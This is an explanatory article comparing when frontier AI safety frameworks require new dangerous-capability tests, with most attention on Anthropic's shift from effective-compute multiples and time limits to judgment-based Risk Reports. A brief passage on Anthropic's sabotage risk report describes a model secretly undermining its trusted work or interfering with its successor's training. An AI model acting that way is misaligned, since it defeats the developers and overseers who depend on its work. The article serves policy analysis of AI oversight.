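# From compute multiples to developer judgment: when AI safety frameworks require new dangerous-capability tests

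## What is an evaluation trigger, and what numbers did the first frameworks set?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will test them for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds any. These capabilities could contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks without human guidance. Three leading companies published their first frameworks within eight months: Anthropic (which makes Claude) in September 2023, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) in December 2023, and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) in May 2024.

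The idea came from METR, a research non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer determine in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its present precautions, and stop scaling up if a model went beyond those capabilities. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests showed that a model had done so. That appeal depends on METR's condition that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It also depends on running the evaluations at the right time, and METR listed their frequency among the details that still needed a great deal of work.

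Choosing when to test is hard because a model keeps changing. It gains ability during its main training run, when engineers fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material), and when they find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. Thorough tests take too long to repeat after every change, but old results may be a poor guide to the current model. The first frameworks therefore used a numerical rule, under which developers would test again when "effective compute" had grown by a certain multiple. All three companies later rewrote their rules. The usual account is that they replaced numbers with their own judgment, but whether that is accurate depends partly on what the numbers were and how firmly each company had promised to follow them.

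### When to test, and which result matters

An evaluation trigger is the change in a model, or the amount of time, after which a framework requires new dangerous-capability tests. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A trigger is like a car's service interval, which determines when the car must be brought in, and a threshold is like the minimum tread depth, which determines when a tyre must be replaced.

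Anthropic (2023) set both capability thresholds and evaluation triggers in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model crosses a capability threshold and belongs at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it achieves a 50% success rate across a set of tasks that probe for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Anthropic may not continue training such a model until it has hardened its security against theft, and may not release it to users until expert testers have tried and failed to get catastrophic help out of it. The evaluation triggers, which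 determine when Anthropic must test for these capabilities, are a multiple of effective compute and a three-month interval.

A model can grow enough to require a test and turn out to be harmless. It can also gain a dangerous ability between tests and cross a capability threshold without anyone knowing. A company could therefore weaken its framework by testing less often, even if it left every capability threshold unchanged.

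Some companies have capability thresholds or rules on evaluation frequency, but not both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in 2024, lists thresholds and the timing of evaluations as separate elements. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and finds thresholds in nine of the policies and rules on frequency in nine, though not the same nine. It lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, only for thresholds, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, only for frequency.

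The documents make the two rules easy to mix up. Anthropic used the verb "trigger" for a test result that sets off a response, not for when testing happens. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the figure 2x in three ways. A model that makes a skilled attacker more than twice as fast at key hacking tasks counts as "medium" risk in cybersecurity. A model that can find and verify a 2x improvement in computing efficiency on its own is an example of "critical" risk in autonomy. Only the third 2x, a doubling of effective compute, concerns when OpenAI tests.

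### What effective compute measures

Training computation, or raw compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it fairly directly from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. But raw compute understates progress because researchers keep finding better training methods, so a model trained this year can outperform one trained with the same number of operations two years ago.

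Effective compute counts such improvements as if they were extra computation. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without any improvements to pretraining (the main training run) or fine-tuning techniques. In simple cases the definition comes down to a multiplication:

growth in effective compute = growth in raw compute × algorithmic gain

Suppose the last model a company tested took 10^25 operations to train. Its next model takes 2 × 10^25, and better methods make each operation as useful as 2.5 were before. Training an equally good model with the old methods would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations, so effective compute has grown 5x. The company must run new tests under a 2x or 4x trigger, but not under a 6x trigger. Raw compute has only doubled, so a 4x trigger based on raw compute would not require new tests.

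The 2.5 is an algorithmic gain, which a developer can't measure directly and has to infer from how well the model performs. Anthropic suggested tracking how capabilities scale, using a measure such as cross-entropy loss on a test set. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it tends to fall smoothly as training compute rises. A developer could train several models of increasing size with the old methods, plot their loss against the compute they used, and find the point on that curve that matches the new model's loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute. The result depends on the choice of test text and on the old methods used as the baseline. If the new model is better than any on the curve, the result also depends on extending the curve past the last measurement.

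Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives its own definition of effective compute in a footnote. It defines the term as a measure of a model's performance that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number, using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's inputs and its performance. Google DeepMind cautioned that effective compute has no direct relationship to model size, but estimated that a 6x increase would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The footnote doesn't show how this estimate was derived, but it fits a common rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training data. If both grow by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute means that each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.45.

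OpenAI used the term without defining it, so the three companies' multiples may not be in quite the same unit. Any comparison of 2x with 4x and 6x, including those below, assumes that the unit is the same.

A measure based on test-set loss would also largely miss post-training enhancements, which are gains in ability made after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning, better prompting or tools. A finished model given a web browser and good instructions may be able to do new things, while its loss on the test text stays the same. From the start, METR meant "scaling" to include plugins, prompting and fine-tuning methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a time interval alongside their multiple to deal with these gains.

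### The wording of the three triggers

Anthropic's rule is the firmest. Anthropic wrote that during training and fine-tuning it "will conduct" an evaluation for the capabilities of the next safety level "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months, to keep track of improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It used stronger wording elsewhere in the policy, writing "we commit to periodically evaluating for ASL-3 warning signs" and referring readers to the protocol that contains the 4x rule. Anthropic described the whole policy as a public commitment, but reserved the right to amend the protocol through a process that required board approval.

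Testing during training matters because a large run can make a new model far more capable than its predecessor before the run ends, and a developer that tests only finished models would find out too late. Anthropic accepted that a half-trained model is hard to test fairly because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so the company committed to doing some fine-tuning partway through training for the tests.

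OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a qualitative standard and gave a number as one instance of it. The framework said OpenAI "will be running these evaluations continually", which it defined as "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This "would include whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". On a plain reading, a 1.5x increase that brought a non-trivial change in capability also called for tests, so the 2x figure was only a minimum within a broader commitment. That commitment relied on developer judgment from the first version, because someone at OpenAI had to decide which changes were non-trivial and which breakthroughs were major.

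Outside readers tended to remember the number and forget the rest of the rule. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shortened the rule to evaluations "at least every 2x increase in effective training compute". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage that looks like OpenAI's own summary: "We will evaluate all our frontier models, including at every 2x effective compute increase". This wording is firmer than the framework's, which has "would include" rather than "will".

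OpenAI's testing clause set no fixed time interval. The company planned to send its internal Safety Advisory Group a monthly report on risk levels, though the group's chair or the company's leadership could change that schedule. One of the worked scenarios at the end of the document also mentions "regular monthly evaluations". That scenario begins with the discovery of a much more effective prompting technique, which raises the forecast of cyber risk to "critical" within six months. So OpenAI had post-training enhancements in mind, but relied on the general standard to cover them.

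Google DeepMind set the largest multiple and worded it the least firmly: "We are aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and also "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". The second interval resembles Anthropic's but is less precise. Anthropic's three months are calendar months, whereas three months of fine-tuning progress could mean either calendar months or the amount of improvement that three months of work usually brings. Under the second reading, a model that nobody was working on would never be due for another evaluation. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework on 17 May 2024, it called the document exploratory and said that it hoped to have it fully implemented by early 2025.

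| | Multiple of effective compute | Time interval | Operative words | Definition of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | "will conduct" | Yes |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, as an instance of a qualitative standard | None | "will be running"; "would include" | No |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "are aiming to" | Yes, in a footnote |

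The multiples alone are not enough to rank the three frameworks by strictness. OpenAI set the smallest multiple, but it worded the commitment conditionally and did not define the unit. Anthropic's multiple was twice as large, but it defined the unit, set a time interval for testing and used an unqualified "will". All three companies took their own measurements, which outsiders could not see.

### How many tests the multiples require

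Multiples compound, so the number of tests grows much more slowly than effective compute. Suppose a company has just tested a model, and its effective compute then rises 100x over several generations of models. Under a 2x rule, a new test is due each time effective compute doubles.

| Trigger | Points at which a test falls due | Tests over a 100x rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2x, 4x, 8x, 16x, 32x, 64x | 6 |
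| 4x | 4x, 16x, 64x | 3 |
| 6x | 6x, 36x | 2 |

A rise by a factor of G under a trigger of k requires log G ÷ log k tests, rounded down. Google DeepMind's multiple is three times OpenAI's and happens to require a third as many tests over this range because of rounding. In the long run, a 6x rule requires one test for every 2.6 doublings, compared with one per doubling under a 2x rule. At the end of the 100x rise, a company on the 6x rule is at 2.8 times the level of its last test, and one on the 4x rule is at about 1.6 times.

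These counts leave out the time intervals, which could easily have produced more tests than the multiples did. Anthropic's two conditions would require tests equally often only if effective compute quadrupled every three months, a 256-fold rise in a year. If compute grew more slowly on average, the three-month interval would require more tests than the 4x rule. For Google DeepMind, the two conditions would match at a 1,296-fold rise in a year, if its three months are read as calendar time.

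The 4x compute multiple was still useful, because a single training run can take a company well past its previous model within weeks, and a quarterly test might come too late. But for most of the year, for a model already in use, the three-month interval was the part of Anthropic's trigger that mattered. A later change to that interval could therefore reduce testing more than a change to the multiple.

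### The safety buffer

A model tested at intervals can become dangerous between tests. The frameworks therefore design their tests to trigger a response before the model reaches the dangerous capability. The margin between the result that triggers a response and the dangerous capability is called a safety buffer, and it is meant to cover growth between tests.

Anthropic gave three reasons why a developer might overshoot, or train a model past a capability threshold when it had planned to stop short: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing partway through a run takes effort, and meaningful tests can be very time-consuming because they probably require fine-tuning. To reduce this risk, Anthropic set out to design tests that a model would pass at a somewhat lower level of capability than the one of real concern. (Passing a test means that the model has shown the warning sign.) It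 aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute, deliberately larger than the 4x interval between tests.

If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a 6x buffer puts the warning sign at 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test is due after a 4x rise, at 396 units, and this time the company finds the warning sign. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue safely during the evaluations.

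If the buffer had been only 4x, the same as the interval, the warning sign would have appeared at 150 units. A clean test at 149 units would have put the next one at 596, just before the danger begins, leaving no time to run the tests or act on the results.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is closer to that second case. In a footnote, it says its "early warning evaluations" will be tests that it is confident a model will pass before the model is 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold. The guaranteed buffer is therefore the same size as the interval between tests. In the example above, a clean test at 99 units puts the next one at 594. The word "before" leaves room for tests that a model would pass earlier, and Google DeepMind promised an "adequate" buffer, but it gave no figure for any extra margin.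 It also treats growth in compute and progress in fine-tuning as alternatives, so a model that went through both between two tests could advance further than either margin allows for.

OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. Several of its safeguards take effect when a model reaches a given risk level or when the company forecasts that it will. OpenAI planned to study scaling trends to make these forecasts. Frequent testing also lowers the need for a buffer, since under a 2x rule a model's compute can at most double between tests.

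Any buffer measured in compute depends on a prediction. To build a test with a 6x buffer, a company has to know, before the dangerous model exists, what early sign a model will show at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. That may be why Anthropic wrote that it had "aimed" to set the buffer at 6x, a weaker verb than the one it used for the 4x interval.

Anthropic also planned for the prediction to be wrong in either direction. If a model passed a test but closer study showed that it was nowhere near the next safety level, meaning the buffer was larger than 6x, Anthropic would build new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the next level during training, it would lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), ask the chief executive and the head of security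 to consider deleting them, and then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

### Why four, two and six

The companies explained why they tested at intervals, but mostly not how they chose the size of those intervals. In its evaluation protocol, Anthropic explained why it tested at regular intervals and why the buffer had to exceed the interval, but not why the interval was 4x rather than 3x or 5x. It treated the figure as adjustable and suggested that higher safety levels might warrant a test at every 2x, or a larger buffer to allow for fast progress in post-training techniques. The stated purpose of the three-month interval is to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools, but the choice of three months is not explained.

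OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 2x, and Google DeepMind gave none for choosing 6x or three months. Google DeepMind's 6x equals the size of Anthropic's buffer, and its framework cites Anthropic's policy as one of its influences, but Google DeepMind did not connect the two figures.

Any such number involves a trade-off. A small multiple means more tests, each of which takes staff time and may delay a run. A large multiple means fewer tests but requires a bigger buffer to compensate, which makes false alarms more likely because the warning sign has to appear while the model is still far from dangerous. METR had warned at the outset about evaluations that constantly raise false alarms. None of the three companies published an estimate of the testing burden or the added false alarms, so a reader in 2024 could not tell whether 4x was cautious or lax.

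The figures still spread to other frameworks. Naver's framework, as METR quotes it, sets a goal of quarterly evaluations, or an earlier one if performance has "increased six times". Naver did explain that it looks at computation because AI systems usually perform better as they get bigger, so "the amount of computing can serve as an indicator when measuring capabilities".

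## What did Anthropic's "notably more capable" standard change in October 2024?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0 of the framework, took effect on 15 October 2024, almost thirteen months after version 1.0. It split testing into two stages. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full tests. Only a model that met this standard needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's full round of dangerous-capability testing. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" with two numbers, one of which was the 4x from version 1.0.

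### How the standard works

A model is notably more capable if it meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the model is "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as 4x or more in effective compute. The second is that "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do. Anthropic's examples were better prompting and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

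Anthropic said it counts the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for how much these methods add. An assessment therefore expires after six months even if nobody has worked on the model since. Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress" had not specified whether time counts when nobody is working on the model.

Anthropic also allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for putting the policy into practice, to order a comprehensive assessment of a model that meets neither condition. If the officer doesn't order one, "no further testing is necessary".

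Anthropic always compares a new model with the last one it comprehensively assessed, which is not necessarily the last one it made, so it can't avoid the tests by dividing a large advance into several small releases. Suppose Anthropic comprehensively assesses a model in January and finishes a new one in April with 2.5x the effective compute. The increase is below 4x and only three months have passed, so the April model needs no comprehensive assessment. In June, Anthropic finishes another model with 1.8x the effective compute of the April one. The total increase since the January model is 2.5 × 1.8 = 4.5x, so the June model needs a comprehensive assessment.

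If the June model had been only 1.5x above April's, the total would have been 3.75x, and no test would have been due until July, when the six months ran out. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to test in both April and July, regardless of how much the models had grown.

Version 1.0 already allowed Anthropic to test in stages, starting with a simple test, such as multiple-choice questions, and skipping the harder ones if the model did badly. But that first test checked for dangerous knowledge. The preliminary assessment in version 2.0 measures how far a model has advanced since the last full assessment, which is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. A model that was close to a capability threshold last time could cross it after a rise of much less than 4x.

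Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote. If an assessment finds a model "just barely below" a threshold, the officer "may" limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards are in place, but isn't required to.

Version 2.0 requires full tests less often than version 1.0, but its comprehensive assessment is more demanding than anything version 1.0 spelled out. Anthropic has to map the most likely ways someone could misuse the model and run tests that give strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills. It has to test versions without safety training, since that training can hide what a model can do, and put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would. It also has to forecast informally how much better the model will do by the next round of testing. If Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough from a capability threshold, it must act as though the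 model had crossed it.

### What stayed and what changed

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that requires tests | 4x in effective compute | 4x in effective compute |
| Time limit | 3 months | 6 months |
| Basis for measuring effective compute | Scaling of capabilities, for example loss on a test set | Performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the capability thresholds |
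| Tests in the middle of a training run | Explicit commitment | Plan to track effective compute during pretraining, with no explicit commitment to test |
| Tests at the officer's discretion | No provision | Yes |
| Time allowed for the tests | No figure | "Ideally" about a month after the model meets the standard |
| Safety buffer | Aim of 6x | No figure |

The longer time limit is the clearest weakening. For a model whose effective compute is not growing, version 2.0 requires four rounds of tests in two years, down from eight under version 1.0.

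Doubling the time limit also made the 4x condition more important. For the 4x condition to require tests as often as the time limit did, effective compute had to grow 256-fold in a year under version 1.0, but only 16-fold under version 2.0, which is much closer to the pace of the field. In an appendix on a different subject, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing 4.2x a year since about 2018, and that better algorithms added a further 2.8x a year. Together these give growth of roughly 11.8x a year, at which rate effective compute takes between six and seven months to rise 4x.

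On that average, the six-month limit is still reached slightly before the 4x condition. But growth also comes in jumps, when a company finishes a large new model, and a jump can meet the 4x condition at any time. Anthropic's decision to test therefore depended on its measurement of effective compute more often than before, when the time limit would usually have triggered testing.

The October 2024 policy also dropped the commitment to test during training runs, along with the promise to do some fine-tuning partway through to make those tests fair. The wording no longer makes clear whether Anthropic must test a half-trained model. A reader could argue that such a model counts as a new one, since the standard applies to "new and existing models" and Anthropic wrote that it planned to track effective compute during pretraining. The change log at the end of the policy doesn't mention that the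 commitment was removed.

### What the 4x now measured

Version 1.0 defined effective compute as an amount of computation and suggested estimating it from a model's performance. Version 2.0 instead defined it by performance. Anthropic wrote that a K-fold increase "represents a performance improvement from a pretrained model on relevant task(s)" equal to the improvement expected from using K times the baseline model's training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, and gave coding and science as examples.

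Cross-entropy loss on general text mixes skill at chemistry with skill at predicting recipes and football reports. Datasets on coding and science are closer to the abilities that the capability thresholds describe, so this measure is better in that respect. But its results depend on which datasets are chosen and how much each one counts, and Anthropic published neither the full list nor the weights.

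Those choices can determine whether a model needs a comprehensive assessment. Suppose a new model performs on coding as if its predecessor had received 6x the training compute, and on science as if it had received 2x. If Anthropic takes the geometric mean and weights the two equally, the result is the square root of 12, or about 3.5x, and the model falls short of the standard. If coding counts twice as much as science, the result is about 4.2x, and the model needs the assessment. Both weightings are defensible. Anthropic did not say how it would combine the datasets, so this is only an illustration, but any average can hide a large jump in one dangerous subject among small gains in others. The policy's only remedy for this is the officer's power to order tests.

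The definition also refers to a pretrained model, so post-training enhancements don't count towards the 4x. In version 1.0 they counted in principle, because the definition covered improvements to fine-tuning as well as pretraining, although test-set loss would have missed most of them. Under version 2.0, a sudden gain from a new fine-tuning method two months after the last assessment would meet neither condition.

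Anthropic called its method for measuring effective compute "an open research question" and said it would explore different possibilities. Because the concept was fairly new, it added, it might replace effective compute with "another metric in a similar spirit". It did not say whether this change would have to go through the normal process for changing the policy, which requires board approval and a change log entry.

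Anthropic still used effective compute for a more serious purpose than scheduling tests. It promised that if a model required the stronger ASL-3 security standard and that security was not yet in place, it would not train any other model of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. The measure could therefore oblige Anthropic to pause a training run, so Anthropic probably did not consider it meaningless.

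### Where judgment entered

The trigger left little room for opinion on three points: the 4x figure, the six calendar months, and the comparison with the last comprehensively assessed model. But Anthropic used its own judgment to decide how often to run preliminary assessments, since the policy asked for them only "routinely" and "as needed". The company also chose the automated tests, datasets and weights that turned a model's performance into a multiple, and it could replace the multiple with another metric.

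The officer's discretion can only add assessments, although it looks like the largest concession to judgment. Anthropic wrote that, in addition to the two conditions, the officer may determine that a comprehensive assessment "is warranted." Nothing in the clause allows the officer to cancel an assessment that a 4x rise or the six-month limit requires, so those two conditions set the minimum.

A separate, less restricted clause made the officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation". A footnote added that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. "Routinely" and "risk-relevant domains" are both open to interpretation, so an officer who read them narrowly could reduce the number of assessments without departing from the text. The power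 to interpret the policy was therefore a greater risk to the trigger than the power to order extra tests.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published with the new version a review of its first year under the policy. The review found a few cases in which the company had not met "the full letter" of its requirements, and most of these cases concern the trigger.

Anthropic's latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic wrote that its teams had used the extra time to improve the evaluations by refining their elicitation, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, naming chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best. Anthropic wrote that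 in one domain the team had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x safety buffer because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

A fourth lapse concerned the content of the tests more than their timing. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, though on one reading of version 1.0 it should have updated it. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance with them.

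Three days is a weak reason to lengthen the testing interval from three months to six, but Anthropic gave a better one in the policy's change log. It had found that testing every three months made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and of work on better methods. This is plausible, because an evaluation with poor elicitation can miss a dangerous ability however often it is run, and two careful rounds a year may well catch more than four hurried ones. But Anthropic did not publish how long a round took, so outsiders can't tell why it needed six months rather than four. A lack of time also doesn't fully explain the missing techniques. Asking a model to reason step by step is a small addition to a test, so its absence looks more like an oversight. Anthropic seems to have thought so too, since its remedy was to start tracking such gaps systematically.

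The review reported no difficulty with the 4x rule, which may be why the figure survived.

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, which was meant to cover growth between tests, because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed. It replaced the buffer with a general requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and with informal forecasts for the period until the next round of tests. Anthropic said this requirement included headroom for improvements in the months after testing, but conceded that their effects were very difficult to estimate.

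Anthropic's own figures suggest that the old 6x buffer would have been too small for a six-month testing interval. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements add about 3x a year, which is 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. A model that stayed just under a 4x rise in pretraining could then gain about 5.3x in total between tests on the old schedule, which fits inside a 6x buffer, and about 6.9x on the new one, which doesn't. The calculation is rough, and the 3x estimate is an average for the whole field. When Anthropic adopted the six-month interval, it also stopped promising a buffer of any particular size.

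In its review, Anthropic argued that the lack of a firm buffer mattered little for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale and its models were still far enough from danger. It claimed that it could not yet produce a reliable number, but added that quantitative predictions "may become necessary".

### Whether "routinely" sets a deadline

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who compares AI companies' safety commitments, objected to the wording of the trigger soon after the new version came out. Anthropic promised to run preliminary assessments "routinely", and only a preliminary assessment establishes that a comprehensive one is due. He thought Anthropic should instead have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

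An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that he saw no difference, because the policy already required the comprehensive assessment every six months that Stein-Perlman was asking for. Another participant pointed out that Version 1.0 had implied that one round must finish within three months of the last, whereas Version 2.0 sets when a round should begin. The old deadline was awkward because nobody knew how long a round would take, which is presumably how Anthropic came to be three days late. Under Version 2.0, testing should "ideally" take no more than about a month, so seven months or more could separate one round's results from the next.

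Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely meant to test at least every six months. But he was bothered that the text didn't plainly say so, which made it harder for someone comparing companies to state what Anthropic had committed to.

Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. The six-month limit is part of the definition of "notably more capable", and the policy doesn't give a date by which Anthropic must check whether a model meets that definition. This hardly matters for the six-month limit, because it is easy to tell when six months have passed. It matters more for the 4x condition, which neither side discussed. Effective compute has to be measured to know whether it has risen fourfold, so a company that measured late would test late without breaking any explicit rule.

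Stein-Perlman worried that six months would be too long for later models, though he did not think it too long for those of 2024. He thought that once models neared a capability threshold and progress sped up, a test from the last six months showing a company's model outside the buffer would no longer be reassuring. Testing the final version of each model before its release would be safer, though he acknowledged that this delays releases and so gives companies a reason to rush the tests. Anthropic had complained of the same pressure under the three-month rule.

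He also doubted Anthropic's statement that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" in its earlier tests was low. The employee conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but wrote that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. This account is less reassuring than the official review. It strengthens Anthropic's case for giving each round more time, and it also means that the first year's clean results depended partly on how far the models were from the thresholds, not only on the quality of the tests.

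### SaferAI's charge of vagueness

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected more broadly that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to qualitative descriptions. It argued that the public now had to trust the company and could no longer hold it to specific commitments. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the field matured, and thought that looser wording would let Anthropic favour scaling over safety as competition grew.

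SaferAI's main example was the definition of ASL-3 for autonomous models. In version 1.0, a model reached that level if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks. In version 2.0, the corresponding test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate progress in AI. SaferAI feared that Anthropic could shift the meaning of such phrases as its models improved.

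Both of these definitions are capability thresholds, which don't determine when Anthropic must test a model. The evaluation trigger had two numbers both before and after the revision. SaferAI's example is therefore evidence that Anthropic loosened its policy, but not that it gave up numerical triggers for testing.

The example is not clear-cut even as evidence about thresholds. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer and that the new threshold for AI research was much higher, but he said the old thresholds had never been as precise as SaferAI suggested, because version 1.0 treated the tasks behind the 50% figure as illustrations. Anthropic also called them "placeholder tasks" in its review. The new threshold is also partly numerical, since Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of average progress within one year, which it put at roughly a 1,000-fold rise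 in effective compute.

SaferAI's complaint is connected to the trigger through what happens after a 4x rise. Under version 1.0, a 4x rise led to tests with passing scores, and a passing score set off a response. Under version 2.0, a 4x rise leads to a written argument about whether the model is far enough from a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. Because the whole process came to depend more on judgment, a reader could easily conclude that the trigger had too. SaferAI's criticism fits only the trigger's unpublished datasets and the weights behind the 4x, but its example did not concern them.

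### The trigger in 2025

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without changing when a comprehensive assessment was due. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March. It added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for AI research in two, so a comprehensive assessment had more dangers to rule out. Version 2.2, the May edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May and narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against.

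The change log lists no change to the trigger in either version, and the wording of the 4x, the six months, the officer's discretion and the rule on "no further testing" is identical in all three versions. The footnote on effective compute is also unchanged, so in May 2025 Anthropic still described its measurement as an open research question and still reserved the right to replace it. The clause remained in force until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, replaced it.

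## When did the numbers leave Anthropic's policy?

Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, dropped the 4x and six-month conditions, along with the preliminary and comprehensive assessments. The two conditions now appear only in the change log, in an entry about the October 2024 revision. Version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic must publish an account of its models' risks, and Anthropic decides whether a new model is enough of an advance to need one outside the regular schedule.

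### The promise made with Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind while version 2.2 was still in force. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. Sabotage here means a model secretly undermining the work it is trusted with, for instance by interfering with its successor's training.

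Anthropic explained the promise on 10 February 2026, when it published the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Under version 2.2, once a model crossed the capability threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It wrote the sabotage report so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

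Anthropic was cautious in analysing the danger without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But it didn't say how to measure "clearly exceeding", and it had promised only to publish a report, not to run tests. For a few months, Anthropic therefore had a numerical trigger for testing but relied on judgment to decide when to report. The promise did at least use a fixed baseline, Opus 4.5.

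Anthropic's admission was about a capability threshold, but it also affects how useful an evaluation trigger is. A rule that requires tests after every 4x rise is most useful when the tests can determine whether a model is below the threshold. If the answer depends on judgment anyway, the exact timing of the tests matters less.

### What replaced the 4x and the six months

Version 3.0 introduced the Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out the threats it has considered, the evidence about each model, its safeguards and its view of the overall risk. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering every model publicly available at the time.

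Two further rules apply between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the report's analysis. If it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion within 30 days. This second rule automatically covers any staff-only model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

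| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of advance | 4x in effective compute | "Significantly more capable", as Anthropic determines | "Significantly more capable", as Anthropic determines |
| Point of comparison | Last comprehensively assessed model | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
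| Time limit | Six months | Risk Report every three to six months | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Internal models | Same rule as for other models | Significant risks beyond those of public models | Misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those of all publicly analysed models |
| What falls due | Comprehensive assessment | Published analysis | Published analysis |

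Anthropic had defined "notably more capable" with two numbers, but it did not define "significantly more capable". It also named no tests for the comparison and set no deadline for making it. In the earlier example, a company assesses a model in January and finishes another in June with 4.5x the effective compute. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment of the June model, while version 3.0 would let Anthropic reasonably decide either way.

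The only number left in Anthropic's policy is the longest permitted gap, which is still six months. The new deadline is clearer than the old one because it requires Anthropic to publish something.

Anthropic also changed what triggers the process. The 4x condition applied to any new or existing model, whether or not anyone was using it. The new rules apply when Anthropic releases a model or starts using it internally, so a model still in training can grow by any amount without triggering them. For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

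### Whether any rule still requires tests

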